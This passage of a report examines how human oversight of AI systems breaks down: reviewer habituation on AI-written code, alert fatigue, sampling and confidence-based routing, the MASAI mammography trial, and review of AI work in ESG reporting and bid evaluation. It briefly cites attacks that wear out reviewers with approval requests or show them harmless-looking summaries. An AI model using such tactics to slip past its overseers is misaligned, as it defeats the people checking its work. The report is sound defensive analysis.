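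*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which AI agents act faster and in greater numbers than their overseers can follow. According to the paper, this can go unnoticed long before any particular failure gets through. Average time per review would probably reveal it sooner than queue length.

Records from software development may show reviewers becoming less careful over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examines reviews on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and review proposed changes to it. The study covers 11,429 reviews over seven months of 2025 by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten changes written by AI agents. Between the earlier and later half of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the median time between a proposal and its review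 rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Between people's first and last tenth of reviews, the number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%.

Yu and colleagues conclude that reviewers were approving out of habit under a growing workload. Approval of human-written code in the same projects did not rise, which is good evidence against general leniency. But they concede that approval may have risen because the agents improved, since all the main ones received updates that year and nobody measured the quality of the code. Better code could also explain the fall in comments, because it gives a reviewer less to comment on. They also report that approval rose with a reviewer's experience and not with the calendar date, but the two increase together for any one reviewer, and half of the reviewers had 17 or fewer reviews, which makes the effects hard to separate. The longer waits suggest a backlog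 but don't show how long anyone spent looking at the code.

The evidence that people stop reviewing altogether is more direct. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 user reports about AI agents that work on people's files, and finds that the user's own review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 cases the agent's actions were approved automatically. Some users had chosen this setting to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 cases the prompt displayed a command without explaining what it would do to the files, so even a careful user could not have judged it. These reports can't show how common the problem is, since people seldom write one when nothing has gone wrong.

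Users who approve an agent's actions automatically may still be supervising it. The *Singapore Consensus* cites measurements by the AI company Anthropic in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often than others but also interrupted their agents more often. They seem to have moved from approving each action ("in the loop") to monitoring the agent and intervening ("on the loop"). Higher interruption rates do not show that they interrupted at the right moments. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people can easily switch from quick, habitual judgement to careful analysis in the middle of a task, and they want developers to add deliberate friction at selected points to prompt the switch.

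### Vigilance and alert fatigue

People who watch a system that seldom fails have a different problem, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. In laboratory studies that began with Mackworth in 1948, participants who watched for brief targets became less likely to detect them the longer they watched. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of this research and describes two explanations from signal detection theory: watchers may become less able to tell targets from non-targets, or they may need stronger evidence before they report one.

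Both changes reduce the hit rate, but their consequences differ. A reviewer might start her shift catching 60% of errors and spoiling 1% of correct outputs. If only her threshold rises, she might end it catching 38% and spoiling 0.2%. She can still distinguish correct outputs from errors as well as she could in the morning, and if the AI is wrong only 1% of the time, her afternoon work leaves fewer errors overall. A manager who tracks only the hit rate would mistake her higher threshold for exhaustion.

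The review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites researchers who attribute much of the decline to a higher threshold, caused more by motivation and effort than by failing perception. That would be encouraging, since feedback on missed errors might lower the threshold, whereas lost sensitivity probably calls for rest. But the explanation is hard to test because, as Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out in *Beyond detection rate*, common vigilance tasks produce too few false alarms for researchers to calculate sensitivity and threshold reliably. The tasks also resemble watching a control panel more than reading a report.

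Too many warnings cause alert fatigue. Most of the evidence comes from hospitals, where software interrupts staff with messages about drugs, tests and diagnoses, often using fixed rules rather than AI. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites one large health system where inpatient staff received 53,106 such alerts a month and spent about 71 hours on them, or less than five seconds per alert.

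The review *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports that staff overrode between 49% and 96% of warnings about drug interactions, depending on the health system. It also describes a medical centre whose system produced 48 alerts per admission. A later check found that 92% of them were clinically insignificant, which left about four per admission that mattered. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it with stricter criteria, which cut the number of alerts by 75%. If all four important alerts survived the cut, one alert in three would matter, up from one in twelve.

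When so many alerts are worthless, a high override rate is partly a sign of good judgement. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* cautions against equating overrides with fatigue, inattention or unsafe care. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* reports that doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in kidney patients. The reason they chose most often was that they would measure the blood pressure again, which is sensible if they did so.

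Some evidence suggests that the volume of alerts is itself harmful. A British study found that nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported a greater loss of vigilance, and overrode more alerts, than nurses who received fewer than 10. But *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review that describes the study, notes that it relied partly on the nurses' own reports and measured them at only one point in time. Nurses with more alerts may also have had sicker patients and less time. Timing also matters. A clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* explained that alerts shown when someone opens a patient's chart appear just when that person is looking for something else. An organisation could move such an alert to a better moment without removing it.

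### Everything, a sample, or later

If the four reviewers in the earlier example had to check all 500 outputs an hour, they would have about 20 seconds for each. In Lijo's model, they would catch 6.5% of the errors, slightly more than the 5% they would catch by spending three minutes on each output they had time for and leaving the rest unchecked. But the model overstates how much quick checks catch, because it assumes reviewers start finding errors the moment they open an output. If they need the first 15 seconds to open and read it, they would catch less than 2%. A rule that somebody must check everything is therefore nearly useless without enough staff to carry it out, although it suits work with few outputs and serious consequences. Faas and colleagues go further and argue that a person who must approve every output is part of the process, and provides no oversight if she approves as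 a matter of routine.

A random sample also misses most errors, since a reviewer who checks 10% of outputs and spots 60% of the errors in them catches only 6% of all errors. The sample is useful for measuring the AI system's error rate. If that rate jumped from 1% to 10% after an update, reviewers checking 50 sampled outputs an hour would go from finding about one error every three hours to finding three an hour. Somebody would probably suspend the system within a few hours. The sample has to be random because reviewers who choose their own cases may avoid the difficult ones.

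A third option is to let outputs take effect and review them later. Faas and colleagues call this asynchronous oversight and expect it to become more common, because it handles large volumes better. Nothing waits for the reviewer, who can also look at similar cases together. However, mistakes take effect before anyone reviews them. If a fault begins at nine in the morning and a reviewer finds it the next day, eight hours of work at 500 outputs an hour leaves 4,000 outputs to recheck. In the university course that Faas and colleagues studied, students had already read the AI assistant's answers by the time a tutor reviewed them. Delayed review works only while an output can still be reversed, so the organisation should set the delay by how quickly the consequences spread.

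### Routing by risk: the MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) in Sweden is a large randomised test of a method that, unlike those above, directs reviewers to the outputs most likely to need them. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, although they find cancer in fewer than one woman in a hundred. Many countries are short of radiologists.

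*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on the whole trial population. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to screening with or without AI. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination. In the AI group, a system called Transpara first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, which made up 7.2% of the total.

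The radiologists could see the scores. For examinations with scores of 8 and above, they could also display marks on suspicious areas, but only after they had looked without them. They were told to recall women in the top 1% of risk for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The AI failed to produce a score for 0.7% of examinations, and the hospital used its standard procedure for those.

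| Result | Reading with AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers detected | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |

The radiologists made 44.2% fewer readings and detected 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), with almost the same number of false positives.

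Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last round. They were the trial's main outcome because they include the cancers that screening missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did so, but it did not show a decrease. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* nevertheless announces "fewer missed cancer cases". A radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) also calls the 12% a clinically relevant improvement, though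 a difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance.

Sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening detected, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. This rise also needs careful interpretation, because every additional cancer that radiologists detect increases sensitivity, including any that would never have made the woman ill. The group with AI had 76 more detected cancers but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the difference is probably cancers that would otherwise have been found at the next screening round, and finding those early is useful. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest grade of in situ cancer, the kind most likely to be harmless, which is reassuring but does not exclude overdiagnosis.

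The trial also can't show that the routing itself improved detection, because the radiologists in the AI group had marks, scores and an instruction about the top 1% as well. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, explain that they deliberately let radiologists see the scores. They hoped to put bias to good use, with high scores making radiologists more alert and low scores making them less inclined to raise false alarms. They also warn that radiologists might come to rely on the scores too much over time.

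Other studies provide stronger evidence for the reduction in work than for the gain in detection. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis of more than a million examinations, found that routing by AI cut radiologists' initial readings by 44% to 70%. Across all ways of using AI, the detection rate was almost the same as with ordinary double reading, and MASAI was the clear outlier among the routing studies. Results also depend on the threshold. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* found, in simulations based on real screening data, that one threshold saved 44% of the workload but missed one cancer that routine screening had found, while a more cautious one saved 37% and missed none.

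MASAI cut readings by 44% but did not measure the time saved. The cut in working time was probably smaller, because the readings it removed were second looks at lower-risk examinations, which are probably the quickest. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, found a median reading time of 25 seconds in Norway's screening programme. Even allowing a full minute per reading, they estimated that screen reading took up only 9% of the radiologists' work at the country's breast centres, so replacing one of the two readers with AI would save 4.5%. Following up each recalled woman takes about an hour. If AI raised the recall rate from 3.2% to 5.5%, the additional follow-up would take more time than the AI had saved.

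### What routing by confidence misses

Lång and colleagues report that, in the first 80,000 women of the MASAI trial, 208 of the 244 cancers detected with AI were among the 2,875 examinations with a risk score of 10. Radiologists found only six among the 30,464 with scores from 1 to 7. These figures may overstate how well the scores separate cases, because they count only cancers that somebody detected, and a radiologist who sees a low score may look less hard. In earlier research with the same AI version, only 45% of interval cancers had received the top score. Under the MASAI rules, the other 55% would have had a single reading. Radiologists in the AI group also detected fewer invasive lobular cancers, which can look subtle on a mammogram, than those in the control group (31 against 40). That could be chance, but overall totals would not reveal a gap like this.

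The trial limited the damage from misleading scores in two ways. A radiologist still read every examination, including those with the lowest scores, and the researchers could later find missed cancers in a regional cancer registry. A company that lets low-risk outputs through unread, and has no comparable way to find missed errors, cannot assume that the trial's results apply to its own process.

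Many organisations would instead choose which outputs to review by the AI system's confidence, its estimate of how likely its own answer is to be right. Suppose the system that produces 500 outputs an hour is wrong in 25 of them, and reviewers check the 50 in which it is least confident. If those 50 contain 15 of the errors and the reviewers catch 60%, they catch nine an hour. They would catch only one or two in a random sample of the same size, so selecting by confidence is worthwhile. But the other ten errors an hour still go out unreviewed, and better reviewers would not change that.

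The errors that escape review are also unlikely to be random. A system that has learned something false, or that meets a type of case missing from its training data, may be wrong with high confidence every time. It may also give no warning when it leaves something out, because confidence scores cover only the text it produced. When AI agents deal with outsiders, those outsiders can also cause errors deliberately. The *Singapore Consensus* cites work by Google DeepMind on attacks designed to tire reviewers with approval requests or to show them harmless-looking summaries.

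Reviewers who see only low-confidence outputs cannot find out how often the rest are wrong, so they should also review a small random sample of the high-confidence ones. Sampling ten an hour would take 30 minutes of review time and, in this example, include nearly two errors in an eight-hour day. That is too few to correct much, but over a few weeks the sample would show whether the confidence scores are still reliable enough to decide which outputs people review. Outputs with serious consequences should go to a person whatever their score, and so should any output without a score.

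## ESG reporting

People who check an ESG report have more time than most overseers, because the company can correct figures until it publishes the report. The report describes how the company affects the environment, its workers and the communities around it, and how events such as drought or new climate laws could affect its business. It combines figures, such as tonnes of carbon dioxide (CO2) emitted, with text that explains them and sets out policies and targets.

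Many people who rely on a company's ESG report never read it. *Toward Trustworthy Evaluation of Sustainability Rating Methodologies* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how rating agencies turn companies' disclosures into scores that guide investors, regulators, consumers and campaign groups. These scores are unlikely to expose a wrong figure. Research cited in the paper found correlations of only 0.38 to 0.71 between different agencies' ratings, so an odd score for one company would not stand out.

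A wrong figure can cost money directly. Suppose a company has a €500 million loan whose interest rate drops by 0.05 percentage points if it meets an emissions target. If an error makes the company appear to have met the target, it underpays by €250,000 a year, and the lender may want that back. The error can also spread to customers that use the company's reported figure when counting their suppliers' emissions. An error in the base-year figure, against which a company measures its progress, distorts the comparison in every later report.

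### Who must report in the EU

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026) limits mandatory sustainability reporting to companies with both more than 1,000 employees on average and a net annual turnover above €450 million. Parent companies apply these thresholds to the whole group. The new scope applies to financial years starting on or after 1 January 2027. Until then, some smaller companies remain covered, mainly listed companies, banks and insurers with more than 500 employees. Member states may exempt those below the new thresholds for 2025 and 2026, according to Accountancy Europe's *Omnibus explained* (2026). Mondaq's *Omnibus I update* gives 19 March 2027 as the deadline for putting the changes into national law.

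The companies covered must follow the European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS). The European Commission has revised these standards, and the revised version is optional for financial year 2026 and mandatory from 2027. Dcycle's *ESRS delegated act delayed Q4 2026* (2026), a software vendor's guide, gives 10 November 2026 as the date the revised version enters into force. According to Linklaters' *EU Commission adopts revised ESRS and voluntary reporting standard*, the first mandatory reports under it are due in 2028. For 2026, companies can also keep the old standards and adopt some of the new reliefs, but they must state which version they used. A reviewer needs to know which version applies, because an AI tool set up for the other one could leave out a required disclosure without any visible error.

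Two of the changes affect how easily a reviewer can check a report. The revision is meant to favour figures over narrative text where possible, which helps because a reviewer can trace a figure to its source. But the directive also lets suppliers and other business partners with up to 1,000 employees refuse to provide more information than a voluntary standard specifies. The reporting company may fill the gaps with estimates. A reviewer can't trace an estimate to an invoice, and has to judge instead whether its assumptions are reasonable.

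The directive makes the members of a company's management and supervisory bodies collectively responsible for ensuring that the report meets the requirements. Most of them will never see the source records, such as electricity bills, so they depend on the people and software that process the figures first.

### One figure from invoice to assurance

Suppose a factory used 4,200 megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity last year, and the emission factor is 0.2 tonnes of CO2 per MWh. The company should report 4,200 × 0.2 = 840 tonnes. The table shows one way to divide the work on this figure between AI and people. In a small company, one person might fill several of these roles.

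| Step | What AI may do | Overseer | What the overseer must know | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice or meter reading | Collect bills and flag gaps | Site energy manager | Which meters the site has and which months each bill covers | A bill is missing or appears twice |
| Extraction | Read the quantity, unit and period | Data analyst | Energy units and the layout of the bills | The tool records kilowatt-hours (kWh) instead of MWh |
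| Emission factor | Match the electricity to a published factor | Carbon accountant | The country, year and method behind each factor | The factor is a year old or belongs to another country |
| Consolidation | Add up the sites and flag outliers | Group controller | Which businesses the group owned, and when | A site that the group sold stays in the total |
| Drafting | Write the text around the figures | Sustainability manager | Why the figures changed | The text gives a cause that nobody established |
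| Internal control | Compare the draft with the database | Internal auditor | How staff produced the figure and who changed it | The draft matches a database that is itself wrong |
| Management sign-off | Summarise changes and open questions | Directors | The business, well enough to question a result | The summary omits an unresolved doubt |
| Limited assurance | Help select and read documents | Outside assurer | What counts as evidence and how large an error matters | The sample misses the faulty site |

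An eight-step process provides fewer than eight independent checks when several reviewers rely on the same extracted data. Suppose three reviewers each have a 40% chance of catching an extraction error when they check the invoice. If all three check it independently, together they would catch 78% of such errors. If only the analyst checks the invoice and the other two compare the draft with the database, the three would still catch only 40%, because the database contains the same wrong number. To get a second independent check, a company needs a second person to compare the figure with the invoice.

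Oversight also requires knowing that AI was used. Assemble's *The State of AI in ESG & Sustainability* (2026) reports that, of 66 ESG leaders surveyed in the first quarter of 2026, 57% said they used public AI tools such as ChatGPT daily. Only 23% trusted such tools, and 80% named inaccurate or invented outputs as a concern. Assemble warns that informal use may continue without standards or a review process. The sample is small, and the report gives contradictory rankings for the same measure, so the percentages are rough at best. The warning is still reasonable, because if an analyst pastes an invoice into a public chatbot, the company's description of its workflow will show a person reading the invoice, and nobody will be responsible for overseeing the AI.

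### When 840 tonnes becomes 0.84

Suppose the extraction tool reads the quantity correctly but records the unit as kWh instead of MWh. There are 1,000 kWh in an MWh, so the system converts 4,200 kWh to 4.2 MWh and calculates emissions of 0.84 tonnes. All the later arithmetic is correct, and the draft may fluently describe the factory's "very low emissions".

A comparison with the previous year would catch this. If the factory reported 945 tonnes then, its emissions would appear to have fallen by 99.9% even though it kept operating. A new factory has no previous year, but the finance department knows what the electricity cost. If the bills came to €504,000, the correct quantity gives a price of €120 per MWh, and the wrong one gives €120,000. Neither check needs AI or much expertise. Ordinary software can hold back the figures for any site whose emissions or electricity price fall outside a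 set range until a person has checked the bill.

The check has to happen at site level. If the whole group emits 50,000 tonnes, the error lowers the reported total by 839 tonnes, or 1.7%. Total emissions could easily change by that much in a normal year, so someone who sees only the group total, as directors usually do, has no reason to object.

### Smaller errors and errors in the text

Most errors do not change a figure by a factor of 1,000. The next table applies some more common errors to the same factory. Last year it used 4,500 MWh at 0.21 tonnes per MWh, which gives the figure of 945 tonnes.

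| What happened | Reported emissions | Change from last year | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 840 tonnes | −11.1% | |
| The tool recorded kWh instead of MWh | 0.84 tonnes | −99.9% | Last year's figure or the price per MWh |
| One of twelve equal monthly bills was missing | 770 tonnes | −18.5% | A count of the bills |
| The tool read 4,200 as 4,020 | 804 tonnes | −14.9% | The bills themselves |
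| The tool used last year's emission factor | 882 tonnes | −6.7% | The year of the factor |

If the company holds back figures only for sites whose emissions have changed by more than 20%, the last three errors get through. Tightening the limit to 10% catches two of them, but it also holds back the correct figure and still lets the wrong emission factor through. The wrong factor is the hardest error to notice because the figure looks normal and the electricity data match the bills. To catch it, the reviewer has to know that grid factors change from year to year and look up the right one.

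Checking every bill against the extracted data is manageable if a company spreads the work over the year. A company with 300 sites and monthly bills receives 3,600 bills a year. At two minutes each, checking them takes 120 hours, or ten hours a month. If the company leaves them all until January, the work takes one person three full-time weeks just when the report is due.

Errors in the text are even harder to catch, because there may be no calculation to repeat. Suppose the draft correctly states that the factory's emissions fell by 11%, but attributes the drop to an energy efficiency programme. The factory produced 10% less than the year before, while its electricity use fell by only 6.7%, so it used about 3.7% more electricity per unit of output. The rest of the drop in emissions came from a cleaner grid. The programme exists, so a reviewer who checks only that and the percentage will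 approve a false explanation. To catch the error, she needs the production figures, which another department probably has.

Specialists can also miss differences in wording. *Empirical Evaluation of Open-Source Large Language Models for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Saad, Borrelli and colleagues, 2026) treats "CO2 footprint reduced by 15%" and "Scope 1 emissions fell by 15%" as the same metric, but they often differ. Scope 1 covers only a company's direct emissions, such as those from its boilers and vehicles, while a footprint may also include emissions from purchased electricity and suppliers. An AI tool that treats the two phrases as interchangeable could claim a reduction across the whole business when only emissions from the boilers fell.

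One remedy is to require a source for each factual statement in the draft, including causal claims marked by words like "because" and "thanks to". If the drafting tool cannot supply a source, a person has to find evidence or delete the statement. This makes the draft duller, but that is a minor drawback.

### How accurate models are on ESG documents

For *ESG-Bench*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o 270 questions about 94 sustainability reports published between 2020 and 2024. The model had to name the page it used for each answer. Two annotators judged each answer, and a third settled disagreements. All were at PhD level and had relevant expertise. They rated 46.7% of the answers correct and 34.8% incomplete, while 15.6% contained hallucinations. In the remaining 3.0%, the model failed to find an answer that was in the report.

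The incomplete answers may be a greater problem for a reviewer than the invented ones. She can catch an invented statement by opening the cited page and seeing that it isn't there. If automation bias leads her to accept an incomplete answer, the error is harder to detect because the answer can match its page perfectly. She will discover the omission only if she reads the rest of the report or already knows what should be in it.

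These results may make current tools look worse than they are. Sun and colleagues varied the wording of questions to make hallucinations more likely, and several generations of newer models have replaced GPT-4o since its release in 2024.

Sun and colleagues also asked GPT-4o whether the source supported its own answers. Its verdicts agreed with the annotators' in 80.4% of cases, which they consider reliable enough to use in training other models. That rate is less reassuring if the model is to replace human review, since it disagreed with the annotators on about one case in five. The model usually judged an answer supported if it had given one, and its verdicts matched its original behaviour in 83.7% of cases, slightly more often than they matched the annotators'. A company that has a model check its own draft should expect it to miss some of the errors it made.

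In a second test, three small open models received a passage and a question, and had to respond "not provided" if the passage did not contain the answer. They were right on 71% to 81% of 300 questions. Sun and colleagues then trained them on examples that identify the topic, find the relevant passages, decide whether those passages answer the question, and then answer. Accuracy rose to between 90% and 96%. Simpler training on ESG questions and answers had mixed results and reduced one model's accuracy from 71% to 63%, so a vendor's claim that its model was "trained on ESG data" means little without test results.

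The best model made 12 errors after the four-step training, and 11 of them were on questions the passage did answer. At 96% accuracy, human review would reduce errors only if the reviewer were more than 24 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one.

Saad and colleagues studied a different arrangement, in which software first searches a collection of documents and a model then answers from what the search finds. The collection held 498 reports from companies listed in the EU, cut into about 259,000 short passages. Seven open models, with 2 to 30 billion parameters, answered 100 questions from a single retrieved passage each. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 1 on several measures:

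- Faithfulness, or how far the retrieved passage supports the claims in the answer, ranged from 0.607 to 0.822.
- Answer relevancy, or how directly the answer addresses the question, ranged from 0.760 to 0.881.
- Factual correctness, or how well the claims match a reference answer, ranged from 0.387 to 0.449.

The model with the most relevant answers had the lowest faithfulness, so reviewers should not assume that the source supports an answer just because the answer addresses the question well. The most faithful model had the lowest factual correctness. This can happen when an answer sticks closely to a passage that contains only part of the relevant information. On average, the retrieved passage covered only about 60% of the reference answer's content.

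The factual correctness score counts both missing and extra claims against an answer, so an answer can lose points for a true statement that the reference lacks. A score of 0.449 therefore does not mean that 45% of the answers were right. The models also had only one passage to work from, a disadvantage that a commercial product would probably avoid. Qwen3 wrote the questions and reference answers, judged the results and was itself one of the models tested. It came first for factual correctness, and Saad and colleagues acknowledge that this overlap may have inflated its scores.

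*ESGBench* (George and Saji, 2025), a separate test with a similar name, comes closest to the 840-tonne problem. George and Saji gave 119 questions about 12 reports to a system that also searched for passages before answering. They counted a numerical answer as correct if it was within 2% of the true value and any unit matched. The system's numerical accuracy was 45.3%. They list unit conversion and scale words such as "thousand" among the causes of error in environmental figures, and warn about variants such as tonnes and kilotonnes of CO2. The test is small and its questions were generated by AI, but it shows that the unit error in the worked example is realistic.

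All of these tests measure models, so they don't show how often a sustainability manager would notice an incomplete answer or a wrong unit. They also use finished reports, whereas much of a company's own work starts with invoices, spreadsheets and emails. Multiplying the models' error rates by radiologists' catch rates would give a precise but meaningless number. A company can learn more by running its tool on last year's invoices, for which it already has checked figures, and giving the results to its own reviewers.

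### Errors that reach investors and boards

In May 2026, Workiva surveyed more than 2,000 professionals in finance, legal, risk and sustainability roles, including over 800 senior executives. Of the executives, 26% said that internal audits of AI use had found errors that had already reached investors, other outside audiences or the board, according to FM magazine's *AI errors and poor data quality fuel investor scrutiny*.

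Workiva sells reporting software, so it benefits if companies worry about their reports. The question also covered more than ESG, so the errors could have been in financial statements or board papers. The 26% is a share of executives, so it does not show what share of reports contained an error, how serious the errors were or whether a person had reviewed the output first. The true share of companies affected could also be higher, because companies can only find errors through an internal audit if they carry one out.

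In the same survey, 84% of executives were at least somewhat confident in the accuracy of AI outputs that appear in annual reports without human review, compared with 76% of practitioners. Executives decide how much review to pay for, though they are further from the work. Only 11% of respondents said their organisation's data were good enough for AI use.

Workiva also polled more than 300 institutional investors, and 89% were concerned about the accuracy of AI-generated information in disclosures. Almost half said they look for errors. Yet 40% also track the percentage of tasks done without human intervention to judge whether AI spending pays off. A company can raise that percentage by removing the reviewer who checks the invoices, and its investors will not see the effect on accuracy until someone finds a mistake.

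### What limited assurance adds

An outside assurer must give an opinion on an EU company's mandatory ESG report before the report is complete. The European Union's directive requires limited assurance, in which the assurer states whether it found anything that suggests a material error. The opinion covers compliance with the reporting standards and how the company decided what to report. Limited assurance is a weaker check than reasonable assurance, the level used in a financial audit. The directive dropped an earlier plan for the Commission to adopt standards for reasonable assurance, to avoid higher costs for companies. It also postponed the Commission's deadline for a common limited assurance standard from 1 October 2026 to 1 July 2027.

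In 2024, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board issued ISSA 5000, an international standard for both limited and reasonable assurance on sustainability information. It requires assurers to obtain "sufficient appropriate evidence", meaning enough relevant and reliable evidence. They must consider where information came from and, where necessary, whether it is accurate and complete. In a limited assurance engagement, they do less of this work and often rely more on questioning staff and comparing figures.

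The factory's electricity bill is good evidence because it comes from outside the company. An AI-written explanation of how the company arrived at 840 tonnes is much weaker evidence, since the tool can explain a figure of 0.84 tonnes just as fluently. The company should keep the bill, the value the tool extracted, the emission factor with its year and source, and a record of who changed what. An assurer can use these records to repeat the calculation in a few minutes, and they also help the company's own reviewers well before assurance begins.

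Even a careful assurer may leave the unit error in the report, because limited assurance concerns material errors. Suppose the assurer treats 5% of the group's 50,000 tonnes, or 2,500 tonnes, as material. The missing 839 tonnes are well below that, and a sample of sites may not include the factory. But if the tool made the same mistake at three factories of this size, the total error would be 2,517 tonnes, which is material. An assurer or internal auditor who finds one wrong unit should therefore check the other sites whose bills went through the same tool before deciding that the error is too small to matter.

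## Procurement and bid evaluation

An official who reviews an AI evaluation of a bid has one advantage over the reviewer of an ESG report, because the bidder has written down what it offers. She can check a factual claim, such as that the bidder proposes no night shift, against the bid itself. But she has to use her own judgment on a claim that the staffing plan is weak, and another competent official may decide differently.

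Planted errors can show how well evaluators catch false statements about a bid, but they can't test opinions the same way because there is no agreed answer to check an opinion against. A buyer can ask only that a person has formed the opinion and can explain it.

### From criteria to award

In May 2025, the US Army invited companies to bid on engineering support work at White Sands Missile Range, a test site in New Mexico. A losing bidder filed a complaint, known as a bid protest, with the Government Accountability Office (GAO), an agency of the US Congress that audits federal spending and decides such protests. GAO's ruling, *TRAX International Corporation* (2026), describes the evaluation in detail.

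The US process of evaluating bids and choosing a contractor is called source selection. A contracting officer runs the tender, an evaluation board assesses the bids, and a single official, the source selection authority, chooses the winner. The table shows who has to exercise judgment at each step and how AI could help.

| Step | What AI could do | Who exercises judgment | What that person decides |
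|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Draft criteria from earlier tenders | The department that needs the work, with the contracting officer | Which qualities are worth paying more for |
| Receipt of bids | Check that all the documents are there | Contracting officer | Whether a gap rules the bidder out |
| Conflicts of interest | Search for links between companies | Contracting officer | Whether a link could bias the bidder's work |
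| Evaluation of each bid | Find relevant passages and draft findings | Evaluation board | Whether the bid supports each finding, and how much it matters |
| Past performance | Summarise ratings from earlier contracts | Evaluation board | How well earlier work predicts this work |
| Comparison and award | List the differences between bids | Source selection authority | Whether a better bid justifies a higher price |
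| Protest | Retrieve the records | GAO or a court | Whether the evaluation was reasonable, and whether an error could have changed the result |

The Army ranked its criteria in words. Mission capability, which covered staffing and the transition from the old contract, was "significantly more important" than past performance. Past performance mattered more than the use of small businesses, and these three together mattered significantly more than price. No software can calculate a winner from such a ranking, so somebody has to decide whether a better bid is worth its price. Other buyers publish numerical weights, which let software calculate the winner from the scores, but an error in a score will carry over into the result unless an evaluator catches it first.

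Even a factual check can require careful reading. The evaluation board credited one bidder, Southwest Range Services, with a plan to keep all existing staff. A competitor, Trax International, objected that the bid mentioned only 97%. GAO found that this figure described what Southwest had achieved at the start of its previous contract, in December 2019. For the new contract, Southwest promised to try to keep everyone. A tool that extracts percentages could easily pick the wrong one, and a hurried reviewer who searched the bid for "97" would think she had confirmed Trax's objection.

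Averaging past performance ratings may not settle which bidder is better. Trax had received the top rating in almost every category for similar work at another test site. Southwest Range had received it in about half the categories, and mostly the next best rating in the rest. A tool that averaged these ratings would have put Trax ahead. The source selection authority saw no meaningful difference, and GAO accepted this, partly because a more recent questionnaire had given Southwest Range the highest rating in every area. Another official could reasonably have preferred Trax, so a decision to override an AI ranking here would not have been right or wrong in the way a radiologist's diagnosis is.

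Some of the necessary facts are not in the bids. Trax also alleged that companies linked to Southwest Range made the kinds of products tested at White Sands, which could tempt the contractor to favor them. The Army assigned a contracting officer to investigate. She obtained sworn statements from two company officers and a list of products the linked companies had delivered to the Defense Department. Staff at the range then checked whether the contractor had tested any of those products and found no evidence that it had. An AI tool could not have answered that question from the three bids alone.

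### Checking 360 findings

Suppose a city assesses 12 bids against 30 criteria, and an AI tool drafts a finding for each bid on each criterion, 360 in all. If an evaluator needs ten minutes to open the bid, read the relevant section and compare it with the draft, checking every finding takes 60 hours. Three evaluators could split the findings and spend 20 hours each, but then only one person would check each finding. If the city allows only 12 hours in total, each finding gets two minutes. In that time, an evaluator can confirm that a quoted sentence exists but can seldom read the text around it.

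The city might decide to check a random tenth instead, which takes six hours. Suppose the tool has fabricated seven of the 360 findings. The evaluators miss all seven if every one of them is among the 324 findings they leave unchecked. The chance that their sample of 36 contains at least one is therefore

1 − (324/360 × 323/359 × 322/358 × … × 318/354) ≈ 52%

This is only slightly better than an even chance, and it holds only if the evaluator recognises every fabricated finding she checks. If she recognises 44% of them, the rate for planted errors in the experiment with teaching videos, the chance of catching at least one falls to 27%. For a 95% chance of including at least one of the seven, the city would have to check 125 findings, which would take about 21 hours.

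The sample contains only 0.7 fabricated findings on average, so it serves as a warning. If it contains even one, the city should check the rest of the findings, or discard the AI findings and evaluate the bids without them. The city must schedule time for this, or whoever finds the fabrication will be under pressure to treat it as a one-off.

Evaluators can also concentrate on the findings that could change the winner. Suppose each criterion is worth up to 2 points and price up to 40, for a total of 100, and a fabricated weakness lowers a bid's score by 1 point. Seven such errors could not have produced an 8-point lead, but one could have produced a lead of 0.8 points. Checking every finding on the top two bids takes ten hours, and in a close contest this is a better use of time than checking a random sample of the same size. Evaluators should also check any lower-ranked bid that a few plausible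 errors could have kept from winning. For example, a third-place bid that is 1.5 points behind may have lost because of two fabricated weaknesses.

This method suits tenders with numerical scores. Where an official weighs strengths and weaknesses in words, nobody can calculate how many errors would change the result, so the evaluators have to check every finding the official might rely on. There are often far fewer than 360 of these.

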